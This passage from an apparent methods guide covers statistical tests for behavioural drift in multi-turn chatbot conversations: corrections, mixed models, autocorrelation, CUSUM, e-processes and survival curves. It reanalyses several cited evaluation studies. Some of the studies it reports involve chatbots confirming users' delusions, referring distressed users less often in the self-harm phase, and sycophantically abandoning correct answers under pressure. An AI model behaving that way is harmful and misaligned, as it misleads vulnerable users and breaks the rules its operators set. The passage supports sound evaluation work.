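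The test controls the familywise error rate even when behaviour has changed at some turns, a property called strong control. It requires the chats to be independent, so chats generated from the same script have to be swapped together.

Reversing signs is only approximately valid for differences from turn 1, because a set of differences and its mirror image are not equally likely. A chat that breaks the rule only at turn 1 has 39 differences of −1. A chat with 39 differences of +1, which breaks the rule at every turn except the first, is much rarer. The approximation should be reasonable with 100 chats, but it would lower the cut-off for z only to about 3.1, from 3.2 under Bonferroni, and the z for turn 40 would still fall short.

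### Cluster-based tests

Drift probably affects neighbouring turns in similar ways, but none of the methods described so far uses this. Brain researchers face the same situation when they compare electrical activity at hundreds of successive moments, and many use cluster-based permutation tests.

The evaluator first marks every turn whose uncorrected p-value is below 0.05, then joins neighbouring marked turns into clusters and adds up the squared test statistics in each. The evaluator then repeats the whole-chat swaps described earlier, this time keeping the largest cluster total from each round. A cluster in the original data is significant if its total exceeds the 95th percentile of those values. This test can detect a run of weak differences even if no single turn would pass Bonferroni, but it may miss a strong difference at a single turn, especially in versions that measure a cluster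 only by its length.

The result applies to the whole series. As *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* explains, the null hypothesis is that data from the two conditions come from the same distribution, and the cluster is not part of that hypothesis. In the support chats, a significant cluster from turn 22 to turn 40 would let an evaluator conclude that the conversation history affects rule-breaking, but not that drift began at turn 22.

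Cluster tests provide only weak control of the familywise error rate, meaning they are sure to limit false positives to 5% only when there is no effect anywhere. When some turns have a real effect, chance differences at neighbouring turns can join its cluster. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, showed this with 20 time points, only the last five of which had a real effect. The point just before the effect had more false positives than the other points without one. Benjamini–Hochberg also has only weak control, because strong effects at some points relax the cut-offs for the rest.

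### Why the first significant turn is not the onset

In the running example, drift begins at turn 2. With 100 chats and counts exactly equal to their expected values, the first significant turn is turn 35 without correction, and no turn is significant with correction. With 400 chats, the expected difference first passes the Bonferroni cut-off at about turn 28, and with 1,600 chats it does so at turn 14. The drift is identical in all these studies, so the first significant turn depends mostly on how much data the evaluator collected.

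Rousselet describes three errors in treating the first significant point as the onset. First, the researcher accepts that there was no effect at earlier points because their tests were not significant. Supporting that claim would require an equivalence test, which a later section covers. Second, the researcher infers a pattern over time from separate tests that do not model one. Third, the researcher treats a significant and a non-significant result as different without testing the difference. In the support chats, turn 34 has p = 0.055 and turn 35 has p = 0.049, but their true violation rates are 18.5% and 18.7%.

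Rousselet also measured how far off such estimates are, in 10,000 simulated brain recordings with an effect that gradually began at 160 milliseconds. These were the typical (median) errors:

| Method | Typical delay | Estimates before the true onset |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms | 1.5% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 40 ms | 5.4% |
| Cluster total | 34 ms | 0.3% |
| Change-point method | 24 ms | 5.6% |
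| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 ms | 32.3% |

The measurements were 2 milliseconds apart, so even the cluster test was typically 17 measurements late. Benjamini–Hochberg had the smallest typical delay only because many estimates that were far too early partly offset its late ones. Better data shortened the delays, but the cluster test was still 18 milliseconds late with three times as many trials. Change-point methods, covered in the next section, at least estimate the onset directly.

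### One planned contrast

If an evaluator only needs to know whether behaviour changes, one planned contrast can replace the 39 tests. A planned contrast is a comparison chosen before seeing the data. For the support chats, it could be each chat's violation rate in the last ten turns minus its rate in the first ten.

The expected rates are 18.8% and 11.2%, a difference of 7.7 points. Assume, as before, that any two marks from the same chat have a correlation of 0.2, however far apart they are. The average of ten marks then has (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.28 times the variance of a single mark, and the standard error is:

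√{[0.28 × (0.099 + 0.153) − 2 × 0.2 × √(0.099 × 0.153)] / 100} ≈ 0.0146

Here 0.099 and 0.153 are the variances of single marks in the early and late turns. The result is z = 5.3, with a p-value below one in a million. The difference is smaller than the 10 points between turns 1 and 40, but averaging ten turns at each end cuts the standard error from 4.5 points to 1.5. There is also only one test, so no correction for multiple testing is needed.

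If the evaluator repeated the study many times, this contrast would detect the drift almost every time. With a Bonferroni correction, at least one of the 39 separate tests would be significant in roughly half of the studies.

The exact figures depend on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.2 between neighbouring marks but faded with distance, as in the AR(1) model, the contrast would still give a much larger z (4.0) than the comparison of turns 40 and 1 (2.0).

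A planned contrast can miss drift that has a different shape from the one it was designed to detect. Suppose the violation rate jumps from 10% to 20% at turn 2 and stays there. The first ten turns then average 19% and the last ten average 20%, so a contrast between them would almost certainly miss the change. Comparing turn 1 with the average of all later turns would give z = 3.6 here, but only z = 1.9 in the running example.

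An evaluator who cannot rule out either shape can plan both contrasts and test each at the 2.5% level. This raises the cut-off for z only from 1.96 to 2.24. Choosing the ten turns that differ most after looking at the curve would amount to running many tests and reporting one.

*Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical self-ratings, uses a contrast of this kind. It tests the change from turn 1 to turn 10 once for each of 32 pairings of a model and a concept. This leaves 32 tests to correct for, instead of the 288 that would result from testing all nine later turns.

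### The self-anchoring study

Harshavardhan's study of self-anchoring also tests a single planned contrast, the model's stated confidence at turn 5 minus its stated confidence at turn 1. Each test uses 15 questions, five each from factual, technical and open-ended domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points (p = 0.029). The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller than one point and not significant.

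Harshavardhan ran two more tests for each model. One compared the confidence change with the change in the repeated fresh runs, and the other tested calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The paper applies Benjamini–Hochberg within each model's set of three tests. For Claude, all three results remain significant, but the confidence change would not under Holm, because its p-value of 0.029 exceeds the second cut-off of 0.025.

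GPT-5.2's smallest p-value, 0.023 for calibration error, is above its Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off of 0.017, and the other two p-values are far above theirs. The paper still lists the calibration error result as significant.

Correcting within each model makes sense if the results for each model answer a separate question. But the paper also concludes that self-anchoring is real and takes different forms in different models, and that conclusion rests on all nine tests. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to all nine leaves only the result for Claude's calibration error significant.

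Even that result may not concern drift. The paper reports F(4, 56) = 22.77 for a comparison across turns, but its effect size of 0.791 matches that F value with 2 and 12 degrees of freedom. A comparison of three groups of five values would have those degrees of freedom, for example the three domains with one value per turn. The test may show that calibration differs between kinds of question, which would be true even without drift.

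The calibration errors also show that comparing only the first and last turns can mislead. GPT-5.2's errors over the five turns were 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629. Comparing turn 1 with turn 5 suggests that calibration became much worse, but a study that stopped at turn 4 would have found a large improvement.

With 15 questions, a test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the average change is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. For Claude, that is about 4 percentage points of confidence, more than the change the study observed. The effective sample was even smaller, because nearly all of Claude's change came from the five open-ended questions, where confidence fell by 9.4 points, while confidence on factual questions did not change. The non-significant results for the other models therefore cannot rule out moderate drift. Harshavardhan had prepared 150 questions, and using all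 of them would have reduced the detectable change to about 0.23 standard deviations.

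## Modelling the score as a trend or a time series

A trend model describes how the score changes over the whole conversation, whereas a planned contrast compares only a few chosen turns. For the support chats, the simplest version fits a line to the scores in each conversation and estimates the average slope.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model combines an average line with each conversation's own departures from it:

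score(i, t) = (β₀ + uᵢ) + (β₁ + vᵢ) × (t − 1) + e(i, t)

Here i is the conversation and t is the turn. β₀ is the average score at turn 1, and β₁ is the average change per turn, which is the drift. Conversation i's starting score differs from the average by uᵢ (its random intercept), and its slope differs from the average slope by vᵢ (its random slope). The last term is noise.

In the support chats, β₀ is 10% and β₁ is 0.26 percentage points per turn. If all chats drift equally, the standard error of β₁ is 0.044 points, or 1.7 points for the rise from turn 1 to turn 40. Averaging 100 separately fitted slopes gives the same precision, but when chats differ in length, the mixed-effects model gives less weight to short chats, whose slopes are noisier.

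For yes-or-no marks, evaluators usually model the log-odds, which keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%:

log[P/(1 − P)] = (β₀ + uᵢ) + (β₁ + vᵢ) × (t − 1)

P is the chance of a violation, and P/(1 − P) is its odds. Each turn multiplies the odds by the same factor.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used this model on debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. One copy defended a position for ten rounds while the other attacked it, and a judge marked at each round whether the defender had switched sides. The slope was 0.50 per round (standard error 0.03), so the odds of having switched grew 1.65-fold each round. At that rate, a defender with a 2% chance of having switched by round 1 would have a 65% chance by round 10.

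### Leaving out random slopes

Kelley and Riedl gave each debate topic a random intercept but no random slope. Many evaluators also omit the random slope, which makes standard errors too small if some conversations drift more than others.

Suppose the support chats have no drift on average, but their individual rises from turn 1 to turn 40 vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average rise over 100 chats then has a true standard error of 2.3 points. A model with only random intercepts gives 1.7 points, because it treats the differences in slope as noise that averages out over the turns. A nominal 5% test would then find a false trend about 14% of the time. With 200-turn chats and the same spread of rises, it would find one about 36% of the time, because extra turns shrink the estimated standard error but not the differences between chats.

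Averaging the 100 marks at each turn and fitting a line to the 40 averages leads to the same error. If this sample happens to contain many chats with rising rates, the averages will lie close to a rising line, and their scatter around it won't reveal the problem.

In Kelley and Riedl's debates, some defenders may give in at once and others never, so the standard error of 0.03 is probably too small. But the slope is 17 times that figure, so a larger standard error would be unlikely to change the conclusion that switching became more common.

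*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people respond to personalized chatbots over repeated sessions, includes random slopes wherever the software could fit them. The slopes for closeness ratings had a variance of 0.12, meaning a typical participant's change per session differed from the average by about 0.35 scale points. Slopes correlated with starting levels at about −0.2, so participants who started out closer tended to gain slightly less.

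Software sometimes fails to fit a random slope, especially when there are few conversations or violations are rare. A cluster bootstrap over whole conversations, or fitting a separate slope to each conversation, still allows for differences in drift between conversations. Dropping the random slope and keeping the model's standard errors is wrong because those standard errors ignore these differences.

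Every source of grouping also needs its own term. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that abandon correct medical answers under pressure, uses one random intercept for each question and one for each model. If the shop ran 20 customer scripts five times each, its analysis would need terms for scripts as well as chats.

### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) describe only the average over all conversations. The evaluator specifies how the average log-odds change with turn number and makes a rough guess at the correlation between marks. The method calculates cluster-robust standard errors, which remain valid even if the guess is wrong, provided there are many conversations.

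*Not What, But How* (2026), an audit of the style of model replies, uses GEE because the three models' replies to each post form a cluster. It reports the fitted log-odds as probabilities and discards any fit with an undefined estimate or p-value, which can happen when a subset has too few replies.

For yes-or-no marks, GEE and logistic mixed-effects models estimate different odds ratios. The overall violation rate in the support chats rises from 10% to 20%, so the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.25, and GEE would estimate the ratio between them, 2.25. A mixed-effects model estimates the ratio within a given chat. If the chats' log-odds are normally distributed with enough spread to produce an ICC of 0.2, that ratio has to be about 2.8 to produce the same overall rise. The overall ratio is smaller because chats with very low or very high rates move by fewer percentage points for the same change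 in odds.

Comparing an odds ratio of 2.8 from one study with 2.25 from another could therefore suggest a difference in drift where none exists. An operator who wants to know how many more false promises customers will receive needs the overall figure. Both methods can also produce predicted rates at turns 1 and 40, which are easier to compare than the odds ratios.

### Lost in Delusion

*Lost in Delusion* illustrates these choices with 4,200 simulated conversations of 16 turns each, covering six chatbots and 30 invented personas. Each persona appears in matched pairs of conversations that start with the same casual turns. The user is only distressed in one version, and in the other also holds a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot is conscious.

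Distress rises through four phases: none, mild, moderate, and moderate with talk of self-harm or harm to others. A judge reads each reply with up to three earlier turns and marks, among other things, whether the chatbot directed the user to outside help. The model for this mark is:

help ~ phase × context + schedule + chatbot + (1 | persona) + (1 | conversation)

Context is either with or without delusion, and the multiplication sign means its effect can differ between phases. The last two terms are random intercepts. The study also measures how far a reply confirmed the delusion and how far it enabled harm. Each of these outcomes has three ordered levels, so the study uses an ordinal version of the same model for them.

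At mild distress, delusional framing multiplied the odds of a referral by 1.62. In the harm phase, this effect was multiplied by 0.39, which reduced it to 0.63. The framing therefore made referrals more likely early on and less likely when the user most needed one. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the factor was 0.72 instead of 0.39, so the reduction was smaller but still significant (p = 0.037).

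The model gives each chatbot its own baseline referral rate but assumes that delusional framing has the same effect on every chatbot. In the matched pairs from the harm phase, however, delusional framing cut OLMo-3-7B's referral rate from 42% to 12% but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 63% to 71%. The factor of 0.39 averages over these opposite effects, so it doesn't describe any one chatbot well. With only random intercepts, the model also assumes that delusion has the same effect for every persona, although safety failures were worse with spiritual delusions than with emotional dependence. The p-values may therefore be too small.

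The logistic scale caused a separate problem for harm enablement, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 never enabled harm in the baseline conversations and the log-odds of a rate of zero are minus infinity. The study marks some of the resulting standard errors as unreliable.

Three schedules vary how long the mild and moderate phases last, which helps separate the effect of distress from the effect of turn number. But the harm phase always occupies turns 13 to 16, so a low referral rate there could come from the subject matter, the length of the conversation or both. The comparison between matched contexts is still sound because both reach the harm phase at the same turn. To measure drift, an evaluator would also need conversations in which the user mentions self-harm at turn 3.

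### Why persistent scores produce false trends

A random intercept accounts for the score level that all turns in a conversation share, but not for persistence from one turn to the next. This persistence matters most when an evaluator fits a trend to a single long conversation.

The usual estimate of a slope is a weighted sum of the scores:

slope = Σ (t − average t) × score(t) / Σ (t − average t)²

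If the noise is independent, its variance is v/Σ (t − average t)², where v is the variance of the noise at a single turn. Now let the noise follow the AR(1) model with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5. Neighbouring turns have nearly equal weights in the sum, so their shared noise adds up instead of cancelling. In a long conversation, this multiplies the slope's variance by:

1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

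The true standard error is √3 = 1.73 times the reported one. The test detects a trend when the slope is more than 1.96 reported standard errors from zero, which is only 1.96/1.73 = 1.13 true standard errors. If there is no trend, a normally distributed slope estimate crosses this threshold about 26% of the time. A longer conversation does not lower this rate, because the true variance is still 3 times the reported one.

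For a lag-1 autocorrelation of ρ, the factor is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Schessl measured autocorrelation in several kinds of conversational metric, and the same calculation gives the rate of false trends for each:

| Kind of metric | Average lag-1 autocorrelation | False trends in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Movement between successive replies in embedding space | 0.17 | 10% |
| Word and sentence structure | 0.38 | 19% |
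| Averages over a moving window | 0.71 | 42% |
| Running totals | 0.91 | 67% |

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports trends over 100 turns for models with an assigned persona. Sarcastic personas became less hostile and cold ones warmer, with p < 0.001 for every reported slope. If the lag-1 autocorrelation were 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 computed as if turns were independent would rise to about 0.06 after correction, so readers need to know how the tests handled dependence between turns. The three measures of sarcasm (harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication) also come from the same replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

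### Modelling the persistence

One remedy is to model the persistence along with the trend:

score(t) = α + β × t + e(t), where e(t) = ρ × e(t − 1) + new noise

The Prais–Winsten method fits an ordinary line and estimates ρ from the residuals. It then subtracts ρ times the previous turn's value from both the score and the turn number, and refits the line. If the AR(1) model is right, the noise in the adjusted scores is independent. The Newey–West method keeps the original line and only widens its standard error.

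These methods can give very different results. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026) simulated noise that depended on the previous two periods and tested for a difference in trend between groups, which is similar to comparing a real conversation with a control arm. Prais–Winsten kept the false positive rate near 5%. Newey–West's rate was 25–30% under mild positive autocorrelation, and under strong autocorrelation it rose from about 22% in short series to about 50% at 100 periods.

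Short series remain difficult to test even with a correction. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019) studied tests for single-patient medical trials. Their false-positive rates became reasonable with fewer than 30 observations when autocorrelation was moderate, but took 30 to 50 when it was high. A single 40-turn chat is therefore at best barely long enough.

With 100 chats, fitting a separate slope to each chat avoids the problem, because the spread of the 100 slopes already includes the extra noise from persistence.

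### When a line is the wrong shape

A straight line can miss a large change that comes early. Suppose the violation rate in the support chats jumps from 10% to 20% at turn 2 and stays there. A fitted line would rise by only 1.4 points from turn 1 to turn 40, because 39 of the 40 turns are level. With a standard error of about 1.7 points, the evaluator would probably report no drift. If the jump came at turn 6, the line would rise by 6.4 points and be clearly significant, but it would wrongly predict further increases after turn 40.

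Real conversations produce early steps. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, then repeatedly asked for more novelty, a stronger design or another component. Over six turns, the proposals' adherence to the constraints fell and then levelled off after turn 2, while their complexity kept rising, so the same curve shape would not fit both scores.

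The shape can also depend on how the user behaves. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) scored the model's position at each of five turns in 289 conversations. The models tended to agree immediately when users debated with them, but resisted at first and gave way gradually when users questioned them directly. Only 31.5% of the conversations had the same verdict at all five turns.

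An evaluator can allow for an early step in the score by including, along with the slope, a term that is 0 at turn 1 and 1 afterwards. A trend in the logarithm of the turn number describes a change that is fast at first and then slows. Splines, which join several short curves, can follow almost any smooth path but need more data. The evaluator can compare these models by fitting each to some of the chats and measuring how well it predicts the rest. The evaluator should hold out whole chats, because a model fitted to some turns of a chat would already have information about that chat's score level when predicting the others.

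Autocorrelation can also cause false positives when testing whether a curve fits better than a line. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) simulated 672 observations with a straight trend and realistic noise. A test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate found curvature 12–14% of the time, even with standard errors adjusted for autocorrelation. Cut-offs simulated from an AR(1) model reduced this to 6–7%.

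The last turn needs separate attention if it has a different task. In Kruthof's study, turn 6 requires a complete final proposal in fixed sections. In a sample of runs, the score for mentioning alternatives rose by 1.42 points on a four-point scale between turns 5 and 6. A line fitted through all six turns would include the effect of this change of format in the trend.

### Scores that return to a level

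Some scores may settle at a level instead of following a line. The simplest model of this is:

next score = a + b × current score + noise

At equilibrium, the next score equals the current one on average, so the equilibrium is a/(1 − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, it is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A score that starts at 0.1 would on average move to 0.18, then 0.244, then 0.295. The remaining distance shrinks by a fifth each turn, and the time needed to halve it is:

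half-life = log(0.5)/log(0.8) ≈ 3.1 turns

If b is 0, the score doesn't depend on earlier scores and varies randomly around a. If b is 1, there is no equilibrium, because every random change stays in the score permanently. If b is below −1, the score overshoots a by more each time.

Dongre and colleagues used a version of this model in *Drift No More?*. Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a test model's probabilities for the next word, q, and those of GPT-4.1, p:

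D = Σ q(word) × log[q(word)/p(word)]

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the test model gives two words equal chances and GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

In the first task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone, personal anecdotes and other changes that conflicted with the rules. The task lasted eight turns, and some runs included reminders of the rules at turns 3 and 6. In the second task, test models played customers of a shop or an airline in the benchmark τ-bench, with reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7.

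Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band in the customer task. Reminders lowered its average by 6–12%, and a judge's ratings of alignment with the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Dongre and colleagues then regressed the change in divergence on its current value. Adding 1 to each slope gives b:

| Model | Reminders | Slope | b | Fitted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
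| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

The paper describes a consistent downward shift in equilibrium with reminders, but the equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b is below −1, so the fitted equation has no stable equilibrium. The figures for GPT-4.1 also conflict. It is the reference model, so it should barely diverge from itself, and the text gives a divergence below 0.05. However, a chart in the same paper shows a level of about 0.7, and the fitted equilibrium is 1.8.

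### Other explanations for levelling off

Short series make b look smaller than it is. An approximate formula for the average estimate from a single series with n steps is:

average estimate of b ≈ b − (1 + 3b)/n

The bias arises because the series' own average follows its random movements, so the scores seem to return to that average more strongly than they do. Each regression in the table appears to use only seven steps, because an eight-turn series has seven steps and all six rank correlations the paper reports alongside the regressions are multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven untied data points.

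With seven steps and a true b of 0.8, the average estimate would be about 0.3, which implies a half-life of 0.6 turns instead of 3.1. Even a series with no equilibrium (b = 1) would give an average estimate of roughly 0.4, with a spread wide enough that estimates of 0.04 and −0.05 would not be unusual. The regressions therefore cannot rule out drift without a limit. Forty turns would reduce the bias, but a true b of 0.8 would still give an average estimate of about 0.7.

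Bounded scores are a second reason for caution. A violation rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rising rate must eventually level off. Suppose that in every turn 5% of the chats still keeping the rule switch permanently to breaking it. The average rate then follows:

next rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × current rate

This is exactly the equilibrium model, with an equilibrium of 100%, although no chat ever recovers. If each turn 10% of the rule-keeping chats start breaking the rule and 10% of the rule-breaking chats stop, the average follows the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. The average approaches 50% smoothly, even though each chat changes abruptly.

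This second explanation applies less to Dongre and colleagues' main measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, than to the judge's 1-to-5 ratings, because the divergence has no fixed upper limit. The best evidence for an equilibrium would be scores that return to the same level from both above and below. In some of Dongre and colleagues' customer dialogues, divergence fell after a reminder and later rose again, which is the kind of pattern to look for. An evaluator could test for an equilibrium in the support chats by inserting several violations into half of the histories and several model refusals into the other half. If there is one, the two groups' violation rates should converge over the following turns.

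### Detecting an abrupt change with CUSUM

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects a lasting change by adding up the evidence for it turn by turn. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to find the step at which a model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the usual rule:

S(t) = max[0, S(t − 1) + Z(t)]

Z(t) is the logarithm of the ratio of the new observation's likelihood after the change to its likelihood before the change. The running total S starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Resetting S to zero whenever it becomes negative prevents a long run of good replies from hiding a later problem.

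For the support chats, let the normal violation rate be 10% and the rate to detect be 40%. A violation adds log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39, and an acceptable reply subtracts 0.41, because log(0.60/0.90) = −0.41. With a threshold of 4, one chat might look like this:

| Turn | Reply | Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Acceptable | −0.41 | 0 |
| 22 | Violation | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 23 | Acceptable | −0.41 | 0.98 |
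| 24 | Violation | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 25 | Violation | +1.39 | 3.75 |
| 26 | Acceptable | −0.41 | 3.35 |
| 27 | Violation | +1.39 | 4.73 (alarm) |

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but detects changes later. If the replies in a stable chat were independent, with a 10% violation rate, a threshold of 4 would give a false alarm about once every 450 turns. About 8% of such chats would have a false alarm within 40 turns.

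However, the rate varies between real chats. In a chat with a steady rate of 30%, S tends to rise and will probably reach 4 before turn 40, even though nothing has changed. Persistence also causes false alarms by bunching violations together.

The evaluator can set a more realistic threshold from conversations known to be stable, such as a control arm. For each control conversation, the evaluator runs the CUSUM through the turns in their original order and records the highest value of S. The 95th percentile of these values is a threshold that about 5% of stable conversations will reach. Shuffling the turns first would break up runs of violations and make the threshold too low. If there is only one conversation and no control arm, the evaluator can fit an autoregressive model with no change point, simulate many series from it and use the highest value of S from each.

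An evaluator with a complete set of conversations can also look back for the most likely turning point by trying every possible break and keeping the one that fits best. The significance test has to repeat this search in every simulated or resampled data set, because the best of 39 breaks will seem large even in pure noise. Fitting a break model also produces a break when the change is gradual. In the running example, the rate rises gradually, but the best single step still falls near turn 21, with an average rate of 12.4% before it and 17.6% after.

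### Why checking after every turn needs a sequential test

An ordinary significance test limits the false positive rate for one analysis at a planned time. An evaluator who tests after every turn and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false positive.

An e-process lets an evaluator check the data as often as they like. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models with fewer labels, defines it as a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops, even if the decision to stop depends on all the data so far. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

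Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain the idea as betting against the null hypothesis. In the support chats, a bettor who starts with $1 could multiply this wealth by 4 after each violation and by 2/3 after each acceptable reply. These are the likelihood ratios behind the CUSUM. If the violation rate is 10%, the bet is fair:

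0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 2/3 = 1

Large winnings are therefore evidence of a higher rate. But a bettor who starts at turn 1 loses money while the assistant behaves well. After 20 turns with two violations, the bettor has about one cent left. The seven replies in the table bring this to only 82 cents by turn 27, when the CUSUM raises its alarm.

An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet at every turn. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, one that adds up the wealth of all the bets and a CUSUM version that takes the largest. Both guarantee that the average number of turns before a false alarm is at least the threshold, but they no longer limit the chance of ever having one. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 turns, and an evaluator who wants 4,000 needs a threshold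 of 4,000, or 8.3 on the CUSUM's logarithmic scale.

A single e-process suits a one-time decision better than continuous monitoring. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses one to certify that an agent system is reliable enough. The certificate is permanent once issued, and in a software test it stayed in place through 340 consecutive failures.

### What the guarantee means when the baseline is dependent

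The betting guarantee requires the chance of a violation to be at most 10% at every turn given everything that happened before, not just on average. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* illustrates the problem with a stream of perfectly dependent outcomes. In the support chats, this would mean that 10% of chats break the rule in every reply and the other 90% never do. The rate across chats is 10% at every turn and there is no drift, but the bettor's wealth reaches $64 after three turns in each bad chat. The test therefore raises an alarm in 10% of chats, twice the promised maximum.

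The test stays valid however earlier replies influence later ones, as long as they never push the chance of a violation above the limit. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests defining change in conversations as a change in a score's distribution given the past. By that definition, a chat with a steady 30% violation rate has not changed, and a monitor that assumes 10% for every chat is using the wrong baseline.

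The most direct way to handle a dependent baseline is to raise the limit. If the shop tests whether the chance of a violation exceeds 30%, ordinary chats below that rate cannot invalidate the guarantee, but the monitor will miss a rise from 10% to 20%.

Another option is to model the dependence between scores. *E-valuator* (2025) monitors step-by-step scores of an agent's work. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), it divides the likelihood of the entire sequence of scores in an unsuccessful run by its likelihood in a successful one. Because this ratio covers the whole sequence, the scores may depend on each other. But in practice the evaluator has to estimate the ratio from earlier runs. With a data-driven threshold, the guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs.

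The evaluator can also make one bet per conversation instead of one per turn. This suits methods that assume independent observations, because whole conversations can be independent even when the turns within them are not. Richter and colleagues' proof relies on independence between batches of prompts, and Zhou and colleagues assume independent observations before a change.

For example, the shop could compare each chat's reply at turn 40 with a matched control reply and multiply its wealth by:

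1 + 0.45 × (real mark − control mark)

The factor is 1.45 if only the real reply breaks the rule, 0.55 if only the control does, and 1 if they agree. If the history has no effect, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely and the bet is fair, whatever happened earlier in the chat. In the earlier comparison of turns 1 and 40, only the real reply broke the rule in 16 chats and only the control did in six. With those counts, the wealth after 100 chats is about $10.60, and at that pace it would reach $20 after about 127 chats. This method needs more data than a single test at the 5% level, but the shop can check the result after every chat. It detects drift across the shop's conversations but doesn't identify when a particular chat goes wrong.

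## Modelling the time to the first failure

Survival analysis models how long a chat lasts before the assistant first breaks its rule. That first violation is the event, or failure, and time is measured in turns.

Some chats never fail, and others end before they have had much chance to. If a customer leaves after turn 15 without a violation, nobody knows when the assistant would have failed, but the evaluator does know that it kept the rule for 15 turns. Statisticians call such a chat censored at turn 15. At each turn, the risk set contains the chats that have reached that turn without an earlier failure, and the hazard is the chance that one of them fails there:

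h(t) = chance of a first failure at turn t, given no failure before turn t

As *Survival prediction models* explains, this discrete-time hazard is a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a hazard in continuous time is a rate. To survive beyond turn t, a chat has to avoid failure at every turn so far, so the survival curve is:

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

Studies of time to first failure can measure time in different units, so readers may need to check which one a study uses. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many replies a model generates before one is unsafe. This count describes repeated sampling, so it doesn't show how a model behaves over a long conversation.

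### A survival curve by hand

Take ten support chats. Six of them fail, at turns 2, 5, 5, 12, 20 and 31. Two customers leave without a violation, after turns 8 and 15, and two chats complete all 40 turns. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the hazard at each turn as the number of failures divided by the size of the risk set:

| Turn | Chats at risk | Failures | Hazard | Survival after this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
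| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 2/9 | 70% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 58% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 44% |
| 31 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 29% |

The risk set shrinks from seven to six between turns 5 and 12 because a customer left after turn 8. The final estimate of 29% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Counting the two customers who left early as successes would give 40%, and dropping them would give 25%.

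Inventing a failure time for censored conversations is also a mistake. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) test models over eight rounds and average the round at which a model's answer first changes between right and wrong. For conversations with no change, their formula assigns 9, but their text gives the value as −1. With −1, a perfectly stable model would get the worst possible average.

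The restricted mean survival time (RMST), the area under the survival curve up to a fixed turn, is a better average. For the ten chats, adding up S(0) to S(39) gives 21.7, so the first failure comes after 21.7 turns on average if chats without a failure count as 40. RMST needs no assumption about the curve's shape, but it depends on the chosen limit.

The definition of failure also needs a threshold if scores aren't yes or no. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains image-and-text models to stay safe in dialogue, scores each turn from −3 to 3. Failure is the first score below 2, and dialogues that stay safe are censored at turn 10. The trained models went longer without failing than the base models, and this held when the threshold varied.

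### Why the hazard can fall while behaviour gets worse

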